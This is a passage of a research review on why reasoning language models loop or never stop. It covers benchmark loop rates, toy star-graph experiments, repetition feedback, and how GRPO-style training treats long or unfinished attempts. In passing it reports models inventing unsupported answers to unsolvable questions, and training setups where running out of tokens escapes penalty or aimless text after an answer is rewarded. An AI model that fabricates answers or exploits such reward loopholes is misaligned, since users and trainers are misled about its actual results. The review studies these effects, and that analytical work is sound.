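Some LoopBench questions have no solution, but the instructions require an answer. One looping response from Qwen3-8B contains the line "there is no solution, but the problem says there is one", followed by the assumption that the model had made a mistake. The main results pool all seven tasks, so they don't show how many loops came from unsolvable questions. Separate rates for solvable and unsolvable questions would show how much of the gap between LoopBench and AIME comes from the unsolvable ones.

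### Do size and distillation matter?

Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and either size or distillation. They conclude that the problem lies in how these models generate text, not in limited capacity. Their own results at temperature 0.6 are less clear than that:

| Model | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
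| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |

Statement loops become rarer with size in both families. The total number of loops also falls with size for the distilled Qwen models, but it stays flat for Qwen3 because its number loops increase. At the other two temperatures, the 32B model in each family also has fewer statement loops than the smallest one.

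This removes much of the disagreement between the two studies. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so long strings of repeating digits should be rare there, and Pipis and colleagues were mostly measuring repeated statements. The two studies agree about the effect of model size on repeated statements. Qwen3's number loops might increase with model size partly because larger models get more of the arithmetic right, if other items also have answers that end in hundreds of zeros.

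DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model distilled from a later version of R1, looped on only 15.4% of LoopBench, the lowest rate of any open reasoning model Duan and colleagues tested. This is good evidence that distillation doesn't have to cause looping. It doesn't test Pipis and colleagues' claim about how often a student loops compared with its own teacher. Duan and colleagues tested QwQ-32B but none of the OpenThinker3 models distilled from it. At 32B, QwQ again looped less than the distilled Qwen, with statement loop rates of 5.8% and 36.0%. A model's particular training seems to predict looping better than whether it was distilled.

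The studies also found very different rates on AIME. The 7B distilled Qwen looped in 49% of responses in one study, while Duan and colleagues found a rate of 16.7%, even at the lowest temperature they used. Only one of the studies included AIME 2024, which could contribute to the gap, but three differences in method could also explain it.

The temperatures were 0 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, a model sometimes picks the second most probable token when the top two are nearly tied.

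Duan and colleagues also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, while Pipis and colleagues used none. A penalty directly discourages loops and also favors the end-of-thinking token, which the model hasn't used yet, so the LoopBench rates might have been higher still without it. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a stronger penalty of 1.2 removed loops altogether but left 73% of the outputs incoherent.

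The studies also define loops differently, and a loop rate is hard to interpret without its definition. Pipis and colleagues count a 30-token sequence wherever it reappears, while Duan and colleagues look for a repeating unit of whole sentences. A response that keeps repeating one phrase with different words in between could count as a loop in the first study but not in the second. When Pipis and colleagues loosened their rule to ten appearances of a 10-token sequence, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read the extra responses and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as responses that repeated a formula for good reason.

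Running one model on the same problems with and without the penalty, and applying both definitions to the saved text, would show which difference matters most.

### Questions with missing information

The impossible items in LoopBench raise the question of whether a model gets stuck simply because a problem has no answer. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* by taking problems with a single correct answer and removing a fact needed to find it. One question gives a book's sale price and asks for the original price without giving the discount. They made 582 such questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 58 from MATH-500. They also made 300 by pairing stories with unrelated questions, and 50 from formulas with undefined symbols.

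On the GSM8K questions, DeepSeek-R1's average response grew from 1,226 tokens to 3,246 when a fact was missing, and the 32B distilled Qwen's grew from 519 to 2,302. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, wrote about 200 tokens either way. It also pointed out the missing information more often, in 46.9% of its answers compared with 16.5% for R1.

R1 expressed doubt about whether the question had an answer in 95.5% of its responses, on average by the second step of its reasoning. It then continued reasoning, rereading the question and guessing what the user meant.

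Most of these runs probably ended. Fan and colleagues report neither a token limit nor a completion rate, but the average lengths of a few thousand tokens would be unlikely if many runs were endless. Their printed examples also end. When asked for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, the reasoning model s1.1-32B wrote roughly 90 paragraphs, interpreted the symbols as Greek numerals, and answered 63.

The formula questions are a possible exception. The 32B distilled Qwen averaged 12,911 tokens on them with greedy decoding. Assuming its finished responses took around 3,000 tokens and the limit was 32,768, about a third of its runs would have had to reach the limit to produce that average. This is close to the 37% of AIME responses in which Pipis and colleagues found the same model looping. Unfinished runs would also have been hard to spot in the scores, because GPT-4o judged only the last two paragraphs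 of each response and would most likely have counted a cut-off run as a failure to point out the missing information.

Fan and colleagues also showed that this behavior spreads easily through distillation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of R1's responses to the formula questions. On GSM8K questions with a missing fact, the model's average response grew from 262 tokens to 2,447, and the share of responses that pointed out the omission fell from 34.0% to 5.2%. Its responses to ordinary questions also grew, from 272 tokens to 1,838, with almost no change in accuracy. The experiment measured length, not looping, but it compares the same model before and after training, unlike the comparisons between students and teachers.

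### Unsolvable problems in 2026

In most newer tests, models invent an answer to an impossible question. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. Even after extra training on such questions, a Qwen3 thinking model noticed that information was missing in 77.8% of cases and declined to answer in 63.6%. When models failed, they typically finished their response with an unsupported answer, often after long hesitation.

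*TSLM* (2026) used 100 impossible versions of the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. The ordinary comparison models identified none of them as impossible and produced invalid solutions. One of these models gave three responses that never ended properly. That rate is low, but these models were trained for the puzzle and were not general reasoning models.

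Two other tests cannot measure how often runs fail to end. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) and *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used a judge model to decide whether a response treated a math problem as solvable. The judge's instructions put incomplete calculations in the same category as confident wrong answers, so an endless run would count as an attempt to solve the problem.

Solvable problems can also lead to long, wrong responses if the model can't read them. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) scrambled the text of math problems and told the model how to unscramble it. On one kind of scrambling, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens per response and got nothing right. The paper calls these responses unproductive loops, but it reports average lengths, not how many responses looped.

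The strongest models may use fewer tokens when a problem is beyond them. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) gave models problems at four levels, from ones with known solutions to very hard open ones. In failed runs, Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also used fewer at the hardest level. The researchers' simplest explanation is that the models give up on each approach sooner when a problem is very hard. This pattern is the reverse of what small models did on AIME, although the open problems are unsolved, not known to be impossible.

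## Theory and toy models: how a trained model gets stuck

Pipis and colleagues trace looping to errors in learning, which are gaps between the probabilities in the training text and the ones a model learns. They describe two ways these errors can cause loops, and they tested both on an artificial puzzle where they had set every probability in the training text.

### When progress is hard to learn

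Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher's text makes progress 70% of the time, for instance with the next line of a proof, and restates a known fact the other 30%. Greedy decoding from the teacher's own probabilities would always make progress at that point.

A student can learn the restatement easily, because it only involves copying something already on the page. The right next line is different in every problem, and the student may not be able to tell which of several plausible lines fits this one. Proposition 3.1 in Pipis and colleagues works out the consequence. There are *n* equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct "hard" action, and one "easy" action that is the same in all of them. The training text takes the hard action with probability 1 − *p* and the easy one with probability *p*. If the learner can't tell the situations apart, the probabilities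 that best fit the training text are

- *p* for the easy action, and
- (1 − *p*)/*n* for each hard action.

The proof is short. Training minimizes the average of −log(probability given to the action that came next). Write *q*₀ for the learner's probability of the easy action and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ for the hard ones. The average is then

−*p* log *q*₀ − ((1 − *p*)/*n*) × (log *q*₁ + … + log *q*ₙ).

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, this is smallest when each one equals its action's overall frequency in the training text, which is *p* for the easy action and (1 − *p*)/*n* for each hard action.

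With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the easy action has probability 0.3 and each hard action has 0.14. The hard actions total 0.7, but greedy decoding picks the single most likely action, which is the easy one. If that action leads back to the same situation, the model picks it again. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. Three indistinguishable hard actions are enough to cause it at *p* = 0.3, since each gets only 0.23.

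A language model chooses individual tokens rather than whole steps. Pipis and colleagues treat an action as a short run of tokens and argue that the proposition applies directly, because training on each token also fits the probability of the whole run. This argument holds for training but not entirely for greedy decoding. If all five candidate lines start with "So", that word has a probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding picks it over the restatement. Greedy decoding picks the easy action only if the candidates already differ from one another at the token where the easy action diverges from them.

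### The star graph

The puzzle builds on a star-graph puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan used in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024). A star graph has a central root with several paths leading out, each ending at a different leaf. The model gets a list of the connections and a goal leaf, and it has to write out the path from the root to the goal, which requires a choice only at the root.

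Ordinary training teaches this badly. At every position, it gives the model the correct path so far, so the model can find each later node by looking up a single connection. The model learns this shortcut early and never learns to choose the first turn, which requires tracing the path back from the goal. It ends up giving each possible first turn about the same probability.

Pipis and colleagues put a start node in front of the root and trained a network with 85 million parameters on two million wandering walks instead of direct paths. At each step, the walk moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The jump is the easy action, and the turn at the root is the hard one. The main version of the puzzle has five paths, each four connections long.

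With greedy decoding, the trained model moved back and forth between the start and the root, which a perfect learner would never do. At higher temperatures it looped much less and its walks were much shorter, but accuracy rose only from below chance to about the 20% expected by chance. The training walks never included a wrong path, so the model had no examples of trying a different path after a jump back. When the training walks instead took a wrong path at the root 20% of the time, accuracy was close to zero with greedy decoding and improved with temperature.

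The proposition also gives a rough prediction of how much looping to expect, although this calculation isn't in the paper. Sampling at temperature *T* is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. At temperature 0.2, the easy action's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.90, so a model with no memory would jump back about nine times before leaving the root. The trained model averaged 6.2 jumps, somewhat fewer than predicted, probably because its input includes the whole walk so far, and its probability of jumping back tended to fall with repeated visits.

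Shortening the paths to two connections made the first turn learnable, and the same network then solved the puzzle almost perfectly without looping. Smaller networks trained on these short paths did loop:

| Layers | Parameters | Jumps from root to start per walk, greedy | Accuracy, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 85 million | 0 | Near 100% |
| 2 | 14.2 million | 10.4 | Between 27.6% and 35.3% |
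| 1 | 7.1 million | 53.0 | 5.6% |

This comparison separates size from training text, which the comparisons between real students and teachers couldn't do.

Under the proposition, the easy action should keep a probability of exactly 0.3, but the small networks also gave it more. Counting each walk equally, the two-layer network gave it 0.36 at the root and the one-layer network gave it 0.53. The large network also overestimated it early in training on the harder puzzle. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks favor simple, common actions, but they haven't tested this.

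### Small errors that keep coming back

A model can also loop when nothing is hard to learn. In a second experiment, the training walk chose one of the five paths at random, each with probability 0.2. It followed the chosen path to the end and, if the leaf wasn't the goal, returned to the start and chose again. To copy this, the model only needed to learn five equal probabilities.

It came very close. The path it visited most kept a probability of about 0.21. Such a small error would hardly affect sampling, but greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, however small its lead.

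The model's errors persisted from one visit to the next. Pipis and colleagues call such errors temporally correlated. The model received almost the same information at each visit, apart from a longer history, and usually favored the same path again. If that path was wrong, the walk followed it to the end, returned and took it again. If the errors had changed at random between visits, the model would usually have favored a different path each time, and the walk would have reached the goal after about five tries.

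A modest change to the training text stopped the looping. The researchers subtracted 0.1 from the probability of each path already visited and split that amount evenly among the unvisited paths. After one failure, the tried path had a probability of 0.1 and the other four had 0.225 each, a gap much larger than the model's errors. With greedy decoding, the model trained on this text always reached the goal and never took the same path twice. The correlated errors therefore matter mainly when the options are almost tied, and training on reasoning text that clearly favors new approaches after a failure should prevent this kind of loop.

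The two mechanisms can also combine to make the model more likely to choose a failed option than an untried one. In a version with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path with probability 0.5 and four of the wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. At first the model can't distinguish the ten paths. After it tries a wrong path, it can identify that path from its history, and the best estimate of that path's probability is 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so greedy decoding returns to the path that just failed. The trained model visited its most frequent path 16.9 times on average, compared with once for a perfect learner. Its accuracy was 15.0% with greedy decoding and 79.8% at temperature 1.

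### Why a loop gets harder to leave

Both mechanisms explain how a loop starts. Repetition then makes the loop harder to escape, an effect researchers noticed in language models well before reasoning models existed. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), Holtzman and colleagues reported that always choosing high-probability text can trap a model in repetitive loops, and they observed this feedback effect in some of those loops.

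Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect by repeating a sentence up to 100 times in the input of a 750-million-parameter model and recording the probability of each token in the next copy. A single repetition raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further repetitions raised it again, until it leveled off. The effect was stronger for sentences with a high initial probability, which greedy decoding tends to produce.

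The effect can be very large. In one example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. The effect also occurs in speech models. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it hadn't come up. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

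This matters even with random sampling. If the model has just repeated a 20-token sentence and each token has a probability of 0.9, the chance of another exact copy is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If each token has a probability of 0.999, the chance is about 98%. Random sampling can easily break a loop in its first few rounds but will rarely break one whose token probabilities have reached 0.999. In the two AIME responses described below, the highest next-token probability climbed toward 1 once the final loop began.

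The star-graph models didn't show this effect by themselves. Pipis and colleagues produced it by making one training walk in 1,000 an endless loop between the start and the root. The probability of jumping back then rose toward 1 over repeated visits. At temperature 0.2, the average number of jumps rose from 6.2 to 33.5, and accuracy fell from 19.8% to 10.0%. So a tiny amount of looping data can be enough to cause the effect. Pipis and colleagues suggest that real models learn it from repeated passages in their training data, but the experiment doesn't test that.

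Researchers still disagree about how far the training text is responsible for repetition. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in training text and in output. They greatly reduced repetition by making the model ignore some repeated words during training. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models of similar size trained on the same text. Each model repeatedly chose the most probable next token given only the previous two. Pythia-160m ended up repeating a single token from 43% of random starting points, and GPT-Neo-125m from only 5%. Something besides the training text must explain this gap, but the test differs greatly from how a reasoning model works because it gives the model only two tokens of context.

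### Two AIME responses

Pipis and colleagues looked for the same patterns in two responses by OpenThinker3-1.5B to AIME 2025 problems, both with greedy decoding.

In the first problem, twelve letters from A to L form six random pairs. Each pair becomes a two-letter word in alphabetical order, and the question asks for the probability that the last word alphabetically contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings, then kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. It moved on briefly, restated the goal several times, then returned to the alphabetical order and never moved on again. One useful insight would have been that no pair can consist of two letters from H to L. This resembles risk aversion, because the model kept repeating an easy fact instead of attempting a harder step.

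The second problem asks how many arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must those in the even positions. It then set aside the last of the even-position digits but still required the other three to add up to 18. That would make the last digit zero, which is impossible. The model noticed the contradiction, started again and made the same mistake about five more times. This looks more like correlated errors, since the model did move forward each time but went wrong in the same way.

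It eventually escaped by making a different mistake, which led it to look for three digits that add up to 17. It found all three possible sets, then listed them repeatedly until the response ended.

In the test on the letter problem, the teacher, QwQ-32B, avoided the loop that trapped the student. The researchers repeated this test at two points in the digit problem. At all three points, they also sampled 50 continuations from each model at each of two higher temperatures, and GPT-5 judged whether the continuations made progress.

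| Where they cut the text | Student, greedy | Teacher, greedy | Progress at 0.7: student, teacher | Progress at 1.0: student, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, before the final loop | Always looped | Never looped | 1 of 50, 34 of 50 | 8 of 50, 32 of 50 |
| Digits, at the first contradiction | Looped 2–3 more times, escaped, then got stuck later | Always fixed the mistake and solved the problem | 19 of 50, 50 of 50 | 21 of 50, 48 of 50 |
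| Digits, in the final loop | Always looped | Always looped | 10 of 50, 34 of 50 | 27 of 50, 42 of 50 |

In the first two rows, the teacher was much more likely than the student to take a useful step from identical text, which supports the explanation based on learning errors. In the third row, however, the teacher got stuck too. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the teacher may have learning errors of its own, or that the student's confused text may have caused the failure. They cite Chiang and Chen's *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias* (2021) as evidence that unnatural text often precedes a loop.

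A larger test suggests that teachers usually can't escape an established loop. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, cut off looping student responses 200 tokens after the repetition began and had a Qwen3-8B teacher continue them with greedy decoding. The teacher kept looping in 93% of cases. It generated only 256 more tokens, so some of these loops might have ended later. But the result fits the self-reinforcing effect, and it means that teachers have a low rate of looping largely because they rarely start loops.

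The digit problem also shows how hard it is to define progress outside a toy task. In the star graph, a step either brings the walk closer to the goal or doesn't. In the third row of the table, progress was defined as correctly counting the sets of digits that add up to 17. But that target came from the model's second mistake, so a perfect count would only have moved the model closer to a wrong answer. Going back to fix the mistake would have been more useful, but it didn't qualify as progress under that definition.

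Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that the toy task only loosely matches real models. Real reasoning steps have no clear boundaries, so nobody can list the options at a given point and measure the probability of each. Several causes may also be acting at once.

### Why temperature is only a stopgap

Pipis and colleagues consider raising the temperature a reasonable fix when the learning errors are small. In the experiment with five equal paths, walks at high temperature were about as short as a perfect learner's, because sampling smoothed out the slight preference for one path.

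When the errors are large, sampling gets the model out of the loop but leaves the correct step with too little probability. In the star graph with wrong turns in its training walks, a perfect learner sampling at temperature 1 would need about 24 moves on average to reach the goal, by a calculation that isn't in the paper. By the same calculation, a learner that couldn't tell the five paths apart would need about 87. This second learner would no longer be stuck, but it would spend most of its moves on wrong paths and jumps back to the start.

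Real models show something similar. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped but still wrote longer responses than their teacher. This is weak evidence by itself, since a small model might need more steps for other reasons. The letter problem gives more direct evidence, because raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the student's useful continuations from 1 in 50 to 8 in 50, still far below the teacher's 32. A higher temperature also doesn't always remove the loops. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on reviews of 200 stories and found that the loop rate fell from 14.5% with greedy decoding to 4.5% at temperature 1.

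Pipis and colleagues would rather reduce the errors during training. They suggest, among other things, finding the points in a teacher's text that the student predicts badly and adding short hints there. They haven't tested this on a reasoning model.

### What the theory doesn't cover

The theory fits loops that begin when a model can't find the next step. It fits the Phi-4 models less well, since they often looped after finding the answer, and mostly on easy problems. By then they only had to finish, which shouldn't be hard to learn. In the star graph, the walk ends when it reaches the goal, so the task offers little evidence about how a model decides it has checked an answer enough.

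The theory also doesn't explain long reasoning that never repeats. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* gives a separate account of how that can happen. It treats reasoning as a series of attempts, each with *n* steps. After every failure, the model looks for the mistake and avoids it from then on. Suppose the model only notices mistakes in the second half of an attempt. Each failure then rules out one late step, but a wrong first step can lead to around 2^(*n*/2) different halfway points. The paper proves that the chance of choosing the right first step stays the same until the model has made that many failed attempts, which is about a million for 40 steps. The model could therefore try something new every time without getting better at starting correctly, though it might still succeed early by luck. If it could reliably find the earliest mistake, the number of attempts needed would grow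 far more slowly with the length of the problem.

The decoding method can also prevent a model from stopping, whether or not the text repeats. Many methods consider only the most probable tokens at each step. If the token that ends the text is never among them, the model can't stop, even if it would always stop eventually when sampling from every token. Welleck and colleagues proved that this can happen in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020). They also designed a model that is certain to stop under these methods, as *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) explains. The same reasoning applies to the end-of-thinking token. The proof doesn't show how many trained models have this problem.

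## Training runs: what models learn from attempts that hit the length limit

The star-graph networks learned only by copying text. Many reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they practise on problems with checkable answers. This could teach a model to stop, because an attempt without an answer usually gets no reward. But a popular training formula penalises long wrong attempts less than short ones, which could teach it to keep going.

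### One training step

The formula belongs to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train R1. The model makes a group of *G* attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward *R*, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which compares it with the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

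Training adjusts the network to increase

(1/*G*) × Σᵢ (1/|*o*ᵢ|) × Σₜ min(*r*ᵢₜ*A*ᵢ, clip(*r*ᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ).

Here |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt *i*, and *r*ᵢₜ is the current probability of its token *t* divided by the probability when the model wrote it. The "clip" term limits how far one update can move that ratio from 1. The original version also penalizes drift from the starting model. Updates make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

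An attempt that reaches the training limit usually has no final answer, so it gets the same reward as a wrong answer. If every attempt at a problem fails, the rewards are equal, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that runs out of tokens on every attempt at a hard problem is therefore not trained to stop sooner on it. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight attempts at each problem in two popular training sets. On more than half of the problems, the rewards were equal because all eight attempts were right or all eight were wrong.

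### Why long failures cost less

The factor 1/|*o*ᵢ| divides an attempt's advantage evenly among its tokens. Suppose a group has four attempts. Two are correct, one gives a wrong answer after 1,000 tokens, and one hits a limit of 10,000 tokens. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so both failures have an advantage of −1. Leaving out the 1/*G* that all four share, the penalty is

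- 1/1,000 = 0.001 per token for the short failure, and
- 1/10,000 = 0.0001 per token for the long one.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified a bias that favors short answers among correct attempts and long ones among wrong attempts. No attempt can be longer than one that hits the limit, so unfinished attempts get the lightest penalty per token of any failed attempt.

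A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how this affects stopping. Suppose the model has written 1,000 tokens. It can stop and guess, with a chance *g* of being right, or continue to the limit without ever answering. At the start of an update, GRPO changes the probability of an attempt as if its score were *A*/|*o*|. With the advantages above, the expected scores are

- (2*g* − 1)/1,000 for stopping, and
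- −1/10,000 for continuing.

Stopping to answer scores better than running to the length limit only if *g*, the chance that the answer is right, is above 0.45. Without the division by length, stopping would score 2*g* − 1 on average and running to the limit would score −1, so stopping would score better whenever *g* is above zero. The calculation leaves out the chance that the model would find the answer by continuing, which is often a good reason to continue.

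Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. It divides by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of by length, and no longer divides by the standard deviation. The penalty for each token in a failed attempt then doesn't depend on how long the attempt is.

### Experiments on the bias

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both methods as rewards rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the rise in rewards had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO. The two methods differ in two terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

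The bias is also older than GRPO. The researchers checked five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an earlier algorithm, and found that all five divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't.

To find out which attempts cause the growth, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, trained another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers became shorter at first and then much longer. When they trained only on correct attempts, wrong answers stayed about as long as correct ones. This fits the bias, but the two models also got different puzzles wrong. The GRPO model solved 71% of the test puzzles and the model trained only on correct attempts solved 54%, so the GRPO model's failures were probably on harder puzzles, which may need longer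 answers anyway.

Wrong answers can lengthen only slightly during training. In *R²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared early and late stages of GRPO training on grade-school mathematics. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. This 5% increase, which they call a "length explosion", was measured on 100 problems, of which the model probably got only about 20 wrong. Harder training problems should produce a stronger effect because more of the attempts fail, as *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out.

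### How much does the correction change?

Removing the bias has little effect on accuracy. *VL Norm* (2025) compared three ways of weighting tokens on Countdown and mathematics, using models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Average scores were 68.0% for GRPO's weighting, 66.2% for Dr. GRPO's, and 67.2% for a third method that gives every token in the group equal weight.

In a test that gives better evidence about length, Mu and colleagues trained the 1.5B distilled Qwen only on its failed attempts, where the bias should be strongest. They then scored it on AIME 2024 with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. A model that had learned to write too much should lose more points under the smaller limit.

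| Training on failed attempts only | 32,768 tokens | 8,192 tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.95% | 29.69% | 5.26 points |
| Length bias removed | 33.18% | 28.28% | 4.90 points |

The correction reduced the loss by only about a third of a point. Training had a limit of 8,192 tokens, which may have kept responses short in both cases. The bias could have a larger effect with longer training limits.

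### Three treatments of unfinished attempts

The reward for an unfinished attempt may matter more than the division by length. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describe three options. The default is to score the attempt as wrong. This can punish sound reasoning just for being long. The second option, overlong filtering, leaves the attempt out of the update. The third adds a penalty that grows near the limit. In their setup, the penalty is

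- 0 up to 16,384 tokens,
- (16,384 − length)/4,096 from there to 20,480 tokens, and
- −1 beyond that.

They add this to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three options then give these rewards:

| Attempt | Score as wrong | Overlong filtering | Growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 18,432 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −1 | −1 | −1 |
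| No answer at 20,480 tokens | −1 | No effect | −2 |

The last two rows show what a model learns about stopping under each option. If unfinished attempts count as wrong, a guess with no chance of being right earns the same reward as no answer. Under overlong filtering, a model can avoid punishment for a wrong answer by running out of tokens. Under the growing penalty, running out of tokens is worse than giving a wrong answer.

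Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that both alternatives helped. They trained Qwen2.5-32B and added their changes one at a time. Overlong filtering raised the score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%, and the growing penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. They also gave every token equal weight, because they had found that very long attempts often contained gibberish and repeated words, which GRPO's usual weighting penalized too weakly. This change added one more percentage point.

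In *VL Norm*, neither filtering nor the growing penalty helped a smaller model on Countdown, despite their gains elsewhere. Filtering produced the longest responses and the growing penalty produced the shortest, as expected from the table.

#### Scoring unfinished attempts as wrong

This option makes models finish more often, but it sometimes lowers their accuracy. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) trained a distilled R1 model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, a quarter of its usual allowance. More than 45% of attempts hit the limit at first, and more than 10% still did after 200 steps. Average accuracy fell by 1.6 points, and accuracy on AIME fell by 4.1. The limit was tighter for AIME, where over 75% of responses ran past 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH-500. A limit of 4,096 tokens lowered the AIME score by 9.7 points.

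Part of this loss in accuracy may come from GRPO rather than the length limit. *DLER* (2025) found that cutting attempts off makes rewards vary more, which distorts the advantages GRPO calculates within each small group. Scaling the advantages across the whole batch recovered the lost accuracy, and responses still became shorter.

Training accuracy can also rise just because more attempts finish. If unfinished attempts score zero, then

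accuracy = completion rate × accuracy of finished attempts.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an early stage of training in which overall accuracy rose while the accuracy of finished attempts fell sharply over the first 100 steps. A larger share of attempts must therefore have finished. The accuracy of finished attempts may have fallen because more attempts on harder problems were finishing, not because the model reasoned worse.

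Some researchers now score a missing answer below a wrong one. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) uses rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for no boxed answer, along with a growing length penalty. An attempt that reaches the token limit without boxing an answer can therefore score as low as −3.

#### Leaving unfinished attempts out

The Skywork team also tried several kinds of filtering. Under one, a growing share of attempts hit the limit during training, while the accuracy of finished attempts kept rising. One would expect this if running out of tokens had become a safe alternative to a wrong answer. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team decided against filtering because it didn't help at later stages with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

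*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found a similar problem in coding models. Filtering out every unfinished attempt made scores rise quickly and then fall, and responses grew toward the length limit. Filtering out only 30% of these attempts made responses grow about as fast. The best final results came from a selective filter, which removes an unfinished attempt, and so spares it a penalty, only if it passes several checks. One check looks for loops by comparing the last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. Taken literally, this catches a loop only if the length of its repeating unit divides evenly into 128, so a loop that repeats every 100 tokens would pass and escape the penalty.

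### Filtering at 8,000 and 20,000 tokens

How much filtering helps depends on what kind of attempts hit the limit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3-8B and its base model under several length limits, with and without filtering. At 8,000 tokens, filtering clearly improved accuracy and made responses shorter. At 20,000 tokens, the benefit mostly disappeared and responses became longer.

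The researchers explain this by looking at the unfinished attempts. In many of those cut off at 8,000 tokens, the model was still reasoning normally, so filtering kept useful work from being penalized. At 20,000 tokens, the model was more often repeating itself or failing to stop, so there was less useful work to protect.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also measured how many unfinished attempts were stuck repeating text. A program searched backward from the cut-off point for repeated text and labeled an attempt "no-stop repetition" if it found enough. In instruction-tuned models, the share of unfinished attempts with this label rose during training without filtering, but fell and stayed low with filtering. They conclude that training without filtering damages a model's ability to end its text, and that filtering protects this ability.

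The share of loops could also rise because the model learns to shorten its normal reasoning, since the share is measured only among unfinished attempts. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts hit the limit at the start of training and 4 of them are loops, a share of 20%. Later, with shorter normal reasoning, only 5 of 100 attempts hit the limit, and 3 are loops. The share has tripled to 60%, although there are fewer loops. Filtering could lower the share by letting more normal reasoning run into the limit. Counting loops per 100 attempts would show which explanation is right.

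Their appendix describes a more direct way for training to encourage endless text. Weaker models sometimes wrote the correct answer and then kept generating aimlessly until they hit the limit. The checker found the answer and gave a reward of 1, so training made the whole attempt more probable, including the aimless text after the answer. Filtering removes these attempts from the update, which could be one reason it helped. The behavior resembles the Phi-4 loops that began after the model had presented its answer, but nobody has shown that such rewards caused those loops.

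### Does reinforcement learning teach models to stop?

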